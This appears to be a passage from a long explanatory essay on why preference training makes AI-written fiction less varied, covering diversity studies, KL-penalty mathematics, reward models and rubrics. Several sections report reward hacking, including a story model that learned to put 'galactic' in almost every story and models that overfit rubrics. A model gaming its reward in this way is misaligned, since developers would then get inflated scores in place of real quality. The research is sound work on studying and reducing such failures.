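A large panel doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. If 55% of all readers prefer D to P, a random panel of 25 will still have a majority for P about three times in ten. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of AI creative writing, argues that when raters agree little more than chance would predict, the majority vote is "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample". It recommends studying the range of preferences and the types of rater who hold them, instead of reducing everything to one win rate.

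Researchers have begun to train story-writing models for particular kinds of reader. *StoryLens* (2026) builds profiles of readers' preferences from real book reviews and trains a model to judge how well a rewritten passage suits a given profile. It then uses that judgment as the reward for training a second model to do the rewriting. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) studies how to combine models to suit individual tastes, with story-writing as one of its tasks. In its comparisons, a judge plays a role, such as the fiction editor of a literary magazine who dislikes clichés and prefers a restrained story with little action to a brisk one with less precise prose.

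Both projects replace the single score for everyone with one that depends on a description of the reader. This is close to the last row of the table, and neither project tests the other rows. No one appears to have trained the same model on the same readers' choices between stories, once with a standard reward and once with Nash learning or another rule, and then checked whether each version still wrote distinctive stories.

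## Can a correctly learned reward still make outputs alike?

Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer the umbrellas to the coffin, and the reward model learns exactly that. A policy that matched the raters' spread of taste would write umbrellas 55% of the time, but the policy with the highest average reward writes them every time. Training can therefore remove most of the variety from a model's output even if every score is right. How much it removes depends on the KL penalty and on what the starting model tended to write.

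Researchers disagree about how much of this sameness there is.

### How alike are the outputs?

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. As Doshi and Hauser did with their stories, they converted each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that two point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

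A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But such responses, like a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the air, will differ whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison using many of the same responses. They measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

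Much, but not all, of the original result therefore comes from the responses being about the same thing. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The new baseline may also be too strict for measuring similarity of style. Language models wrote both texts in every pair, so if all models share a hushed cadence, it would raise the baseline too and would not show up in the comparison.

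Settling this would require human responses to the same requests, which neither team has. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

The missing human baseline matters most for the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that these fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses offering several comparisons. In 2,150 of the original responses, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. So there is one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, with hardly any second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer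 and colleagues tried.

People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows whether closer to 80% or 30% of people would do so when asked for a metaphor for time. The higher figure would mean the models are reproducing a human habit, and the lower one would mean something in training has exaggerated it.

### Where variety disappears

Neither of these studies compares models before and after preference training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a paper on AI fiction, reviews some studies that do. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that keep recurring in AI stories to preference data rather than to the much larger body of text that base models learn from. If they are right, the daughter named Sarah at the funeral probably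 came from the preference data.

Supervised fine-tuning contributes too. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to fine-tuning data that are much less varied than the text the base model first learned from, and reports that the loss gets worse in larger models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) follow three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through the later stages of training. They conclude that the training data determine how much variety survives, and that having the model write out its reasoning before answering does not by itself cause the loss.

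Even with ideal fine-tuning data, the mathematics of preference training predicts a loss of variety that no improvement in the reward model would prevent.

### From 55% to 98%

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the exact solution for the trained policy and compare two responses. The constant Z(x) cancels, leaving

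> log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

The first term on the right is how much the starting model favored A over B. The second is the gap in reward divided by β. If 55% of raters prefer A, a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The table shows how often the trained policy would write A if it could write only A or B.

| KL weight β | A was 10% of the starting model's openings | A was 50% | A was 90% |
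|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

Only the cell with an even start and a β of exactly 1 matches the raters. The same calculation works for kinds of opening if all openings of the same kind have the same score.

As with the wise remarks about grief, the left-hand column shows that a weak penalty doesn't always favor what was common before. GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to find the β at which two responses become equally likely, which is about 0.09 here. Above that value, the opening that was more common in the starting model remains more likely, and below it, the opening that raters prefer becomes more likely. Outside a narrow range around 0.09, one opening dominates.

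Whether a penalty is weak depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 would make the better of two equally common responses about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

Before chatbots became popular, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing the reward alone always collapses a language model onto a degenerate distribution. In their Bayesian view of the penalized version, the starting model is the prior belief about what to write, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. Setting the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1 is like counting each piece of evidence ten times. If a poll of 100 people about which opening they prefer came out 55 to 45, that would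 be weak evidence, but counting it ten times would treat it like the same result from 1,000 people, which would be strong evidence.

### Does real training go that far?

The exact solution describes training that runs until it can't improve any further, but real training usually stops earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers.

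Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favored from the start. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because when two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and 1 should have stayed more common at any value of β. Some of the collapse must therefore come from how training searches for the solution. A model that happens to produce a few extra 2s early gets rewarded for them, produces more, and has fewer chances to be rewarded for a 1.

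A second experiment used ordinary creative requests and produced much less collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model against a public reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each request. The average was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard methods, a difference well within the margin of error. One measure of variety, based on embeddings, fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while a measure of varied wording rose. So a model can gain a good deal of reward without coming close to the collapse that the formula predicts for the end of training. Outsiders can't tell how close the leading companies' models come, because they don't know what rewards and penalties the companies use or when they stop training.

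### When two openings are equally good

In the table, variety disappears because raters slightly prefer one opening. It can also disappear when two openings are equally good but one is more typical. Zhang and colleagues derive this from typicality bias. Putting their reward, which adds a bonus for typical text to a response's true quality, into the exact solution gives

> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( ( r_true + α · log π_ref(y|x) ) / β )

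The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponential of (α/β) · log π_ref is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, so the two factors of π_ref combine:

> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true / β )

If two openings have the same true quality, the last factor is equal for both, so only the exponent can change their proportions. Without typicality bias, the exponent is 1 and the proportions stay the same whatever the penalty. Any positive bias raises the exponent above 1, which makes the more common opening more common still relative to the other.

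Suppose the starting model writes one of two equally good openings 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.57, the estimate from helpfulness ratings, and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Raising the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 to that power gives odds of about 15 to 1, so the trained policy writes the first opening about 94% of the time and the second about 6%.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α per token, while the derivation uses whole responses. For openings of 200 tokens, the equivalent weight is about 0.003, which gives an exponent of 1.03 and hardly changes the 60:40 split. Two long passages with probabilities that close are almost equally typical word for word, so raters would have no reason to notice the difference.

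A fairer calculation starts from the 59% preference that Zhang and colleagues' data imply for a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36, which multiplies the odds of the more typical response by nearly 40 when β is 0.1. So the bias could have a large effect after all, at least between openings that clearly differ in how typical they are. The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the same base model used to measure typicality. In practice, developers usually start from a fine-tuned model, so the bias would pull that model back toward responses that are typical under the base model.

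Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as more fundamental than flaws in the training algorithm, because it would narrow the output even with perfect optimization. But in their formula the effect depends on α/β, the strength of the bias divided by the strength of the penalty, so a minor bias can become serious when the penalty is weak, and a strong penalty leaves even a strong bias with little effect. The reward would have learned the raters' choices correctly whether α reflects a bias or an honest taste, and the policy would still exaggerate those choices.

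### Is this a Goodhart failure?

The policy in the 55:45 example hasn't been over-optimized, by the test that separates over-optimization from faithful learning. If fresh raters compared each policy's openings with a fixed set that is half umbrellas and half coffins, a policy that always wrote umbrellas would win 50% of its comparisons against umbrellas and 55% against coffins, or 52.5% overall. The policy trained with β at 0.05 would win 52.4%, and the one with β at 1 would win 50.25%. As the reward predicts, approval keeps rising when the penalty weakens. But lowering β from 1 to 0.05 raises approval by only about two percentage points, while the coffin's share of the output falls from 45% to 2%.

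The answer is different if the target is to match the spread of raters' choices. If the policy starts from an even split, a very strong penalty keeps it at about 50:50. Weakening the penalty to 1 moves the policy to 55:45, which matches the raters, and weakening it further moves the policy away from their split. The average reward, which is the proxy here, rises the whole time, while the match with the raters improves and then gets worse. That is the pattern of a Goodhart failure, even though the reward model has scored every opening correctly.

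GX-Chen and colleagues describe the loss of variety as "a natural consequence of correctly solving the RL problem", so they would probably not call it a failure of optimization. They want developers to choose a different problem. Their description seems the most useful one because it changes what a developer should do. Better data would help if the reward model had misjudged the openings, but when the reward model is already right, better data would give the same 98:2 ratio.

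Raters chose between two openings, but nobody asked them how often they would like to read each kind, so they never asked for a 55:45 split either. The developer decides that by setting β, often for other reasons, such as keeping the text grammatical or stopping the policy from exploiting the reward model. The developer could at least see the effect of this choice by using the formula to predict, from the starting model, the rewards and β, how common each kind of opening should be after training. If the trained policy matches the prediction, the objective explains the sameness. If the policy is much less varied than predicted, something else caused the sameness, as must have happened in the runs that settled on 2.

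### Training a model to match its raters

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the split in raters' preferences as the target for the trained model. In their example, a reward model perfectly reflects a preference of 51% to 49%. Without a penalty, the trained model would always give the majority's answer. The KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the starting model, prevents this but biases the result toward whatever the starting model preferred. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, and the trained model ignores the people who prefer it.

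Replacing the KL penalty with another measure of distance from the starting model doesn't help, because the starting model's preferences still affect the result. Xiao and colleagues instead worked backward from the result they wanted. They allowed the penalty to be any smooth function of a response's probability, required the best policy to match the raters' choices, and solved the differential equation that follows. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, only one function works:

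> maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ]

This objective rewards the policy for being unpredictable and does not include the starting model. Its solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so a reward gap of 0.20 between two responses produces a 55:45 split whatever the starting model. Xiao and colleagues call the method preference matching. They would use it only where the answer depends on opinion or taste, because a model should not get arithmetic wrong as often as people do.

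The first version produced gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model, was 2,344 for one small model, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the huge number of possible responses. Nearly all strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model trained on readable text may score them almost at random. Even if each meaningless string gets only a tiny probability, their combined probability can exceed that of all the readable ones.

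Their solution applies the new objective only to responses to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. With this change, Llama 2 produced readable text, and the mismatch between its preferences and the reward model's fell about 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. In a second model it fell by 41%. The improvement is partial, and the result depends on the starting model again. An opening like the one about the second-cheapest coffin might well fall below the cutoff and so still be subject to the KL penalty.

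It is also unclear whether the outputs became more varied. Xiao and colleagues use entropy as a measure of diversity, and it was lower with preference matching than with ordinary training in all nine settings they tried with Llama 2. For the result above, it was 0.79 compared with 1.05. These figures appear to be averages per token, and the preference-matching responses were more than twice as long, so whole responses may still have varied more. Matching raters' preferences between pairs of texts doesn't guarantee a varied set.

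The formula also favors kinds of opening that include more texts, because it gives every text its own share. Suppose a prompt has 990 readable umbrella openings and 10 readable coffin openings, all with the same reward. A policy that matched preferences perfectly would write umbrella openings 99% of the time, even if raters were evenly split between the two kinds. To match taste in kinds of opening, the developer would first have to decide what counts as a kind. Near-duplicates cause the same difficulty for the Borda count.

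### Rewarding answers the model seldom gives

GX-Chen and colleagues set a less ambitious goal, to make every good enough response equally likely. Their method, MARA, sets a quality threshold and leaves rewards below it unchanged. Each response above the threshold gets the same base reward plus a bonus, which is larger for responses the starting model was less likely to write. The bonus is just big enough to cancel those differences in probability.

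In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both answers about equally often. On the creative requests, the number of distinct kinds of answer averaged 4.14 in one version and 4.62 in another, compared with 3.88 to 3.96 after standard training. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the second version's gain is likely to be more than noise. The embedding measure was no better than with standard training. A reward model not used in training scored both versions' outputs higher than those from standard training, so the variety doesn't seem to have lowered quality.

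The method ignores how much better one response is than another once both pass the threshold. This might be an advantage for a funeral opening, given how unreliably reward models score style. But the reward model's scores still determine which responses pass, so the method doesn't help the coffin opening if it scores below the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward a single answer comes from maximizing the average reward, and that the KL penalty only pushes back against it. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability the policy currently gives it, so that rare successes count for more. The policy then learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This works for tasks where a reward of zero means failure, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points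 to every score would make the policy write good and bad openings almost equally often.

Developers can also put the missing variety back into the training data. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, collect responses from both a base model and its trained version. They have the trained version rewrite the base model's responses, remove any that are unsafe or don't follow the request, and use the rest to build pairs for Direct Preference Optimization. This could well bring back unusual ideas, such as a burial at sea, but because the trained model does the rewriting, they may come back in the same style as everything else.

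### Asking for five openings at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which users can try without waiting for developers to change how they train models. The user asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with the probability of each. They reason that even a model that has collapsed onto one answer gives the most likely reply to the request it receives, which is one particular joke when the user asks for a joke, but a range of jokes when the user asks for a range.

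In their clearest demonstration, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name one American state at a time, and it kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely followed how often each name appears in a large collection of web text.

In tests on continuing poems, continuing stories and writing jokes, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and recovered about two-thirds of a base model's variety. The tests covered several models, all now some generations old, and the larger ones benefited more. Users can increase variety further by asking for responses with low probabilities. Asking for too many responses at once lowers their quality.

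These results suggest that preference training hides much of a model's variety without destroying it. Recovering that variety could help a writer who wants ten ideas for a funeral scene, though it may do less for the style of each one.

Simpler changes to the request also have some effect. Jiang and colleagues tried only min-p, a way of choosing the next word that is meant to increase variety. Most responses were still similar, and they concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, and they tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One asked the model to be a poet known for startling images, and another told it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it.

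All five rewordings spread the embeddings further apart. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, and about twice as many responses couldn't be classified. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so a request for startling imagery may produce more original metaphors or just more confusing ones. This is also a reason for caution about the figures for verbalized sampling, because a higher diversity score doesn't always mean more ideas.

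### Different words, same story

Stories can score well on the usual measures of variety and still share a shape. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, finds that the range of emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls over a story) and the range of opening types both narrow, even when developers use training methods designed to preserve variety. Those methods are usually judged by how much the wording or embeddings differ. Ten funeral stories could use different words, names and settings and still all begin with the weather and end in quiet acceptance.

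The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits implicit signals in the preference data and so amplifies them. Two different explanations would fit this. Raters may slightly prefer stories that end in acceptance, in which case the reward is right and training exaggerates the preference, as in the 55:45 example. Or the reward model may have learned to score such endings highly for some other reason, perhaps because the better-written stories in its data happened to have them. To find out which, researchers could write pairs of stories that differ only in their emotional arc and ask raters to choose. If raters preferred acceptance about as strongly as the reward model predicts, the narrowing would come from the training objective, and collecting more of their choices wouldn't reverse it.

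## How should creative quality be supervised?

If a reward model doesn't accurately reflect its raters' preferences, collecting more choices from the same raters can help. If the raters chose too quickly to show their considered taste, more choices made just as quickly won't help. And if the developer wants the judgment of different readers, no change to the task will supply it. A remedy for one of these faults can also make another worse.

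| What went wrong | What to change | How the change can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model misreads raters' choices | Collect fresh choices on current outputs, or fit a better reward model | Training exaggerates a slight preference that the old reward model had missed |
| Raters' quick choices differ from their considered taste | Change the rating task | Slower ratings mean less data, so the reward model makes more errors |
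| The raters are the wrong judges | Recruit other raters | One group's habits replace another's |
| Training exaggerates a preference that the reward model learned correctly | Strengthen the KL penalty, or reward variety | The outputs keep more of the starting model's habits, or get worse |

A more accurate reward model can make prose more uniform. Suppose again that 55% of raters prefer the umbrellas to the coffin, and the starting model writes both equally often. A poor reward model that gives the two openings the same score leaves the split at 50:50. A perfect one raises the umbrellas' share to 88% with β at 0.1, and to 98% if the developer trusts it enough to halve β.

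### When a better reward model isn't enough

Misreading is a real problem in fiction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories that would score well with a public reward model, which had learned from people's preferences between stories. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the language model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

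The word alone doesn't show that the reward model was wrong. The prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum whose readers may well enjoy science fiction, and training can turn a slight preference into a habit of the model. The falling benchmark score is a better sign of over-optimization, though an AI judge, not human readers, scores that benchmark.

The researchers tried an obvious fix on a second task, in which a model plays a counselor. They listed the bad habits that the first reward model had encouraged, built about 15,000 pairs of replies with and without them, and added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. A policy trained on the new reward model improved and then got worse, just as before, and most of its bad habits were new.

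However, people made no new comparisons for this experiment. The researchers built the new pairs by rule, preferring replies that avoided the listed habits and that the old reward model already scored highly. The result is evidence against patching known faults one at a time. It is much weaker evidence against collecting new human comparisons every few rounds, which Gao and colleagues' formula supports.

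### Turning professional edits into a reward

Raters who compare two responses usually have to pick one even if both are bad, but an editor can write a better version. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a reward model from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited. The writers made about eight changes to each paragraph, and each version had a quality score from 1 to 10.

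In one AI-drafted paragraph, a narrator waits in a car during a storm as the rain intensifies, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The editor kept the rain but cut the comparison to a heartbeat. With this and other edits, the paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

For each paragraph, the researchers trained the reward model on both a comparison, in which the edited version was always better, and the two scores. They then tested the model on five collections of paired texts. The table compares its accuracy with that of Pangram, the AI-text detector, which doesn't measure quality and picks the text that looks more human.

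| Pairs | Edit-trained reward model | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Published fiction and AI versions of it | 99.8% | 100% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories, ranked by experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions, ranked by experts | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot responses, chosen by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The reward model's average of 74% depends partly on the first row, where spotting AI text is enough to pick the preferred text. No reader judged the pairs in the first or fourth rows, because the researchers assumed that the established author's text was better. The third row is the best evidence that the model learned something about quality, since experts ranked those texts and the detector did little better than chance.

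The last row suggests the choice of raters matters, because a reward based on trained writers' edits was useless for predicting the public's votes. But none of the models tested predicted more than 60% of those votes correctly, so many of the votes may be unpredictable.

To test whether the reward model could improve new writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to list a paragraph's weak phrases, rewrite each one, and insert the rewrites, as the writers had done. They took 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, and had a model edit each one 20 times. The reward model scored the edits, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers then ranked each draft against its highest-scoring edit and an edit picked at random from those that remained. Three of the writers ranked each set, and the fees totaled about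 $3,000.

The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. So a typical edit helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits.

The paper's abstract reports that experts preferred the selected text 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the reward gap was more than one point. It seems safer to read these figures as how often the experts and the reward model agreed, which is how the paper describes them elsewhere, because it measured agreement across all pairs of texts, including drafts against random edits. A single writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart. These rates are respectable, given that trained readers in the excerpt experiment agreed with one another about three times in four.

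Picking the best of 20 is fairly mild optimization, though. By Gao and colleagues' measure, it moves the output about 1.4 units from the original model's, while reinforcement learning can move it much further. The reward model was trained on only 1,000 of the edited paragraphs, so it probably has errors that a more heavily optimized policy would exploit.

### Rubrics, and how they can miss good prose

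A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the dialogue reveals character", that an AI judge applies one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn the results into a reward:

> reward = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w_K · s_K

Here s₁ is the judge's score on the first of K criteria and w₁ is that criterion's weight. Developers can read a rubric and change it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model. They can also generate a new rubric for each request, as *Writer-R1* (2026) does for open-ended writing.

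A rubric rewards only what its author thought to write down. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) put "nice-to-have style" in the optional category, below facts and reasoning. That makes sense for a factual question, but for a funeral opening, style is most of what matters.

Researchers at Meta found that standard rubrics can make an AI judge's taste worse. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave judges a section of a published academic paper and a leading model's attempt at the same section. When asked only which was better, the judges preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 helped design, they preferred it 100% of the time. These rubrics listed everything the section might mention, so they rewarded a summary of the whole paper and penalized human authors for leaving things out.

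Li and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions used to generate rubrics, so that the rubrics would score good human writing above model writing. The new rubrics rewarded selection and economy. On papers not used for the revisions, human sections went from 4.2 points behind the model's to 2.8 points ahead. The rubrics also scored well-written human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6 but poorly written ones only 0.37 above it, which suggests that the rubrics measured quality as well as whether a person wrote the text.

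The researchers used the same method for fiction. They gave a model part of a public-domain book, cut off mid-scene, and had it write the continuation. The rubrics came from comparisons with what the authors, including Pulitzer and Nobel winners, wrote next. Training raised a fairly small model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where the authors' own text gets 10. The best of the leading models tested scored 6.8.

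In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 19 times out of 20. They were judging their own method, and the untrained model was a weak baseline that produced similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". Still, the margin is large, and the result is rare evidence from human readers that reinforcement learning can improve fiction when the reward comes from expert prose.

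Models can overfit to a rubric as they can to any other reward. In the academic-paper task, one round of training raised the model's score on the first set of rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human authors' 10. Li and colleagues then built a second set to expose the trained model's remaining weaknesses. The trained model scored 7.0 on this set, while the untrained model scored 10.4. Another round of training on both sets raised the trained model's score to 10.4.

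### Would expert-trained rewards produce a house style?

A reward learned from experts is still a single score, so training can exaggerate the experts' preferences too. Writers often cut clichés, ornament and explanation from the paragraphs they edited, so a model trained hard on that reward might answer every request in spare, understated prose. The coffin opening would probably score well, but a long, digressive sentence like David Foster Wallace's might not. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't measure how alike their selected texts were, so this is a guess.

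Their next step shows how a developer can build a house style into the data. To teach the reward model about writing better than edited AI text, they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and scored each paragraph 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines and scored each 7.5. Because the scores depended on which group the author belonged to, the weakest paragraph by an award winner scored higher than the best one by a student.

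The retrained model gave work by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. It gave students' imitations of those authors 8.6, well above the 7.5 assigned to student work in training. So the model had learned features of the prose itself, not just how to recognize the kind of writer. Students could reproduce those features, and a language model presumably could too.

The best evidence of drift comes from the stories that Li and colleagues' model wrote. Its sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, compared with 17 for the original authors. Its semicolons rose from 0.15 per hundred words to 1.44, compared with the authors' 0.91. The model had moved toward literary prose and then past the original authors on both measures, and the AI judge continued to reward it.

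These are averages, so they don't show that every story sounded the same. Li and colleagues also found a simple partial fix, a small added program that rewarded sentence lengths, punctuation and other countable features close to those of the human text. The average sentence fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

Their task should also discourage a house style, because the model has to continue each book in that book's own style and no single voice can suit them all. Having a panel of experts rate unrelated stories on one scale doesn't provide this protection, even if the experts are varied.

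### Changing the rater's task

A rater could judge several outputs together. Baldo and colleagues have the best evidence that this changes what training rewards, although their judges are AI models. Every five training steps, one model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for undesirable habits that several share, and adds at most one habit to a list. Another model checks each new output against the list, and training subtracts half a point for every habit the second model finds.

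The list of penalized habits can include ones that are harmless in a single response. In the counseling task, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose to about 60% when the reward model was the only signal. With the penalties, it rose at the same rate until the habit was added to the list, then fell. For stories, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without.

Timing matters because of how this kind of training uses rewards. The model writes 16 stories for a prompt, and training encourages each story according to its advantage:

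> advantage = the story's reward − the average reward of the 16 stories

If 15 of the 16 stories contain a listed habit, the half-point penalty lowers the group's average by about 0.47, so the one story without the habit gains about 0.47 in advantage. If all 16 contain it, the penalty lowers every reward and the average by half a point, and no advantage changes. So a penalty can work only while the model sometimes writes without the habit.

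Nobody appears to have trained a writing model on people's choices between sets of stories. Collecting those choices would be slow, since a rater might have to read ten openings instead of two. Judging longer texts doesn't seem to be enough on its own to prevent formulaic writing. The stories full of "galactic" were produced using a reward model that scored whole stories, and in the counseling task, a reward model that was given the earlier replies in a conversation still rewarded formulaic ones.

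There also seems to be no published test of training on delayed or repeated ratings of prose. Showing raters the same pair twice measures how firm their preference is, while a delay, or a lot of reading in between, may change it. A developer could have some raters read thirty of the current model's openings before making any choices. If they chose the umbrellas less often than raters who hadn't read the openings, the usual rating task would be missing the effect of repetition.

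Asking raters to write a critique before they choose might be an easy way to slow them down, but the effect of the writing is unknown. Chakrabarty and Dhillon analyzed raters' written explanations from the excerpt experiment, which had no comparison group that chose without explaining.

Explaining a choice might even distort it. In a 1993 experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students who analyzed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than students who hadn't. A rater who has to defend a choice between two funeral scenes may similarly favor the qualities that are easiest to put into words.

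Critiques are more clearly useful for passing expert judgment on to cheaper judges. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert grader critiques a short story and then scores it, and a rubric helps a weaker grader rank stories as the expert does. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a story reward model that explains its judgments. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that AI judges of creative writing should compare two texts, because a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a point of comparison. These designs may make scores more consistent without ensuring that the judge's standard is good.

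AI help for human raters is the riskiest of these ideas if the assistant recommends a winner. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between published fiction and AI versions of it, it chose the published text only 7.5% of the time. In another case, a model chose its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, partly for its "emotional depth". Raters who trusted such advice would pass the model's preferences on to the next model. No one appears to have tested how much the advice would sway raters.

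An assistant that finds and counts patterns is safer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped trace the goblins by comparing outputs with and without creature words. The "Nerdy" reward scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. A similar tool could show a rater that forty of the model's last fifty funeral stories included umbrellas, and leave the choice to the rater.

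### What developers have done

Unusually, the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published details of how it trained a model known for its writing, Kimi K2 (2025). For requests without checkable answers, including stories, the model compared pairs of its own responses against several rubrics. The general rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Two stricter rules forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. None of these mentions originality or voice, although Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

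Moonshot kept updating the judging model on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that this would improve its judgment of other tasks too, but practice in judging mathematics may not improve a model's taste in stories. The company also made K2's choice of words more random early in training so that K2 would try more varied responses. Lambert, in Interconnects, attributes the praise for K2's writing to careful work on data or training, but outsiders can't tell which part of that work helped. Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favor answers that sound more certain than they should.

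In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 and promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that he said OpenAI had chosen to focus on technical abilities. His explanation supports Lambert's view that style loses out when training has many goals, and suggests that giving writing more weight would be a simpler remedy than any new rating task.

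According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026), the complaints behind that admission were that GPT-5.2 was harder to read and less fluid than earlier models. They weren't about bland prose, and a developer who responded to them would make the prose smoother.

### The case for a plain default

Most people who ask a chatbot about a tax form want an answer they can read quickly. Lambert says that good writing would be "legitimately worse" for most of what he uses AI for, and that much of the text AI agents produce will never be read by people. A distinctive style also divides readers, so it's risky to use with someone who hasn't expressed a preference. On this view, developers should leave the default plain and offer other styles on request.

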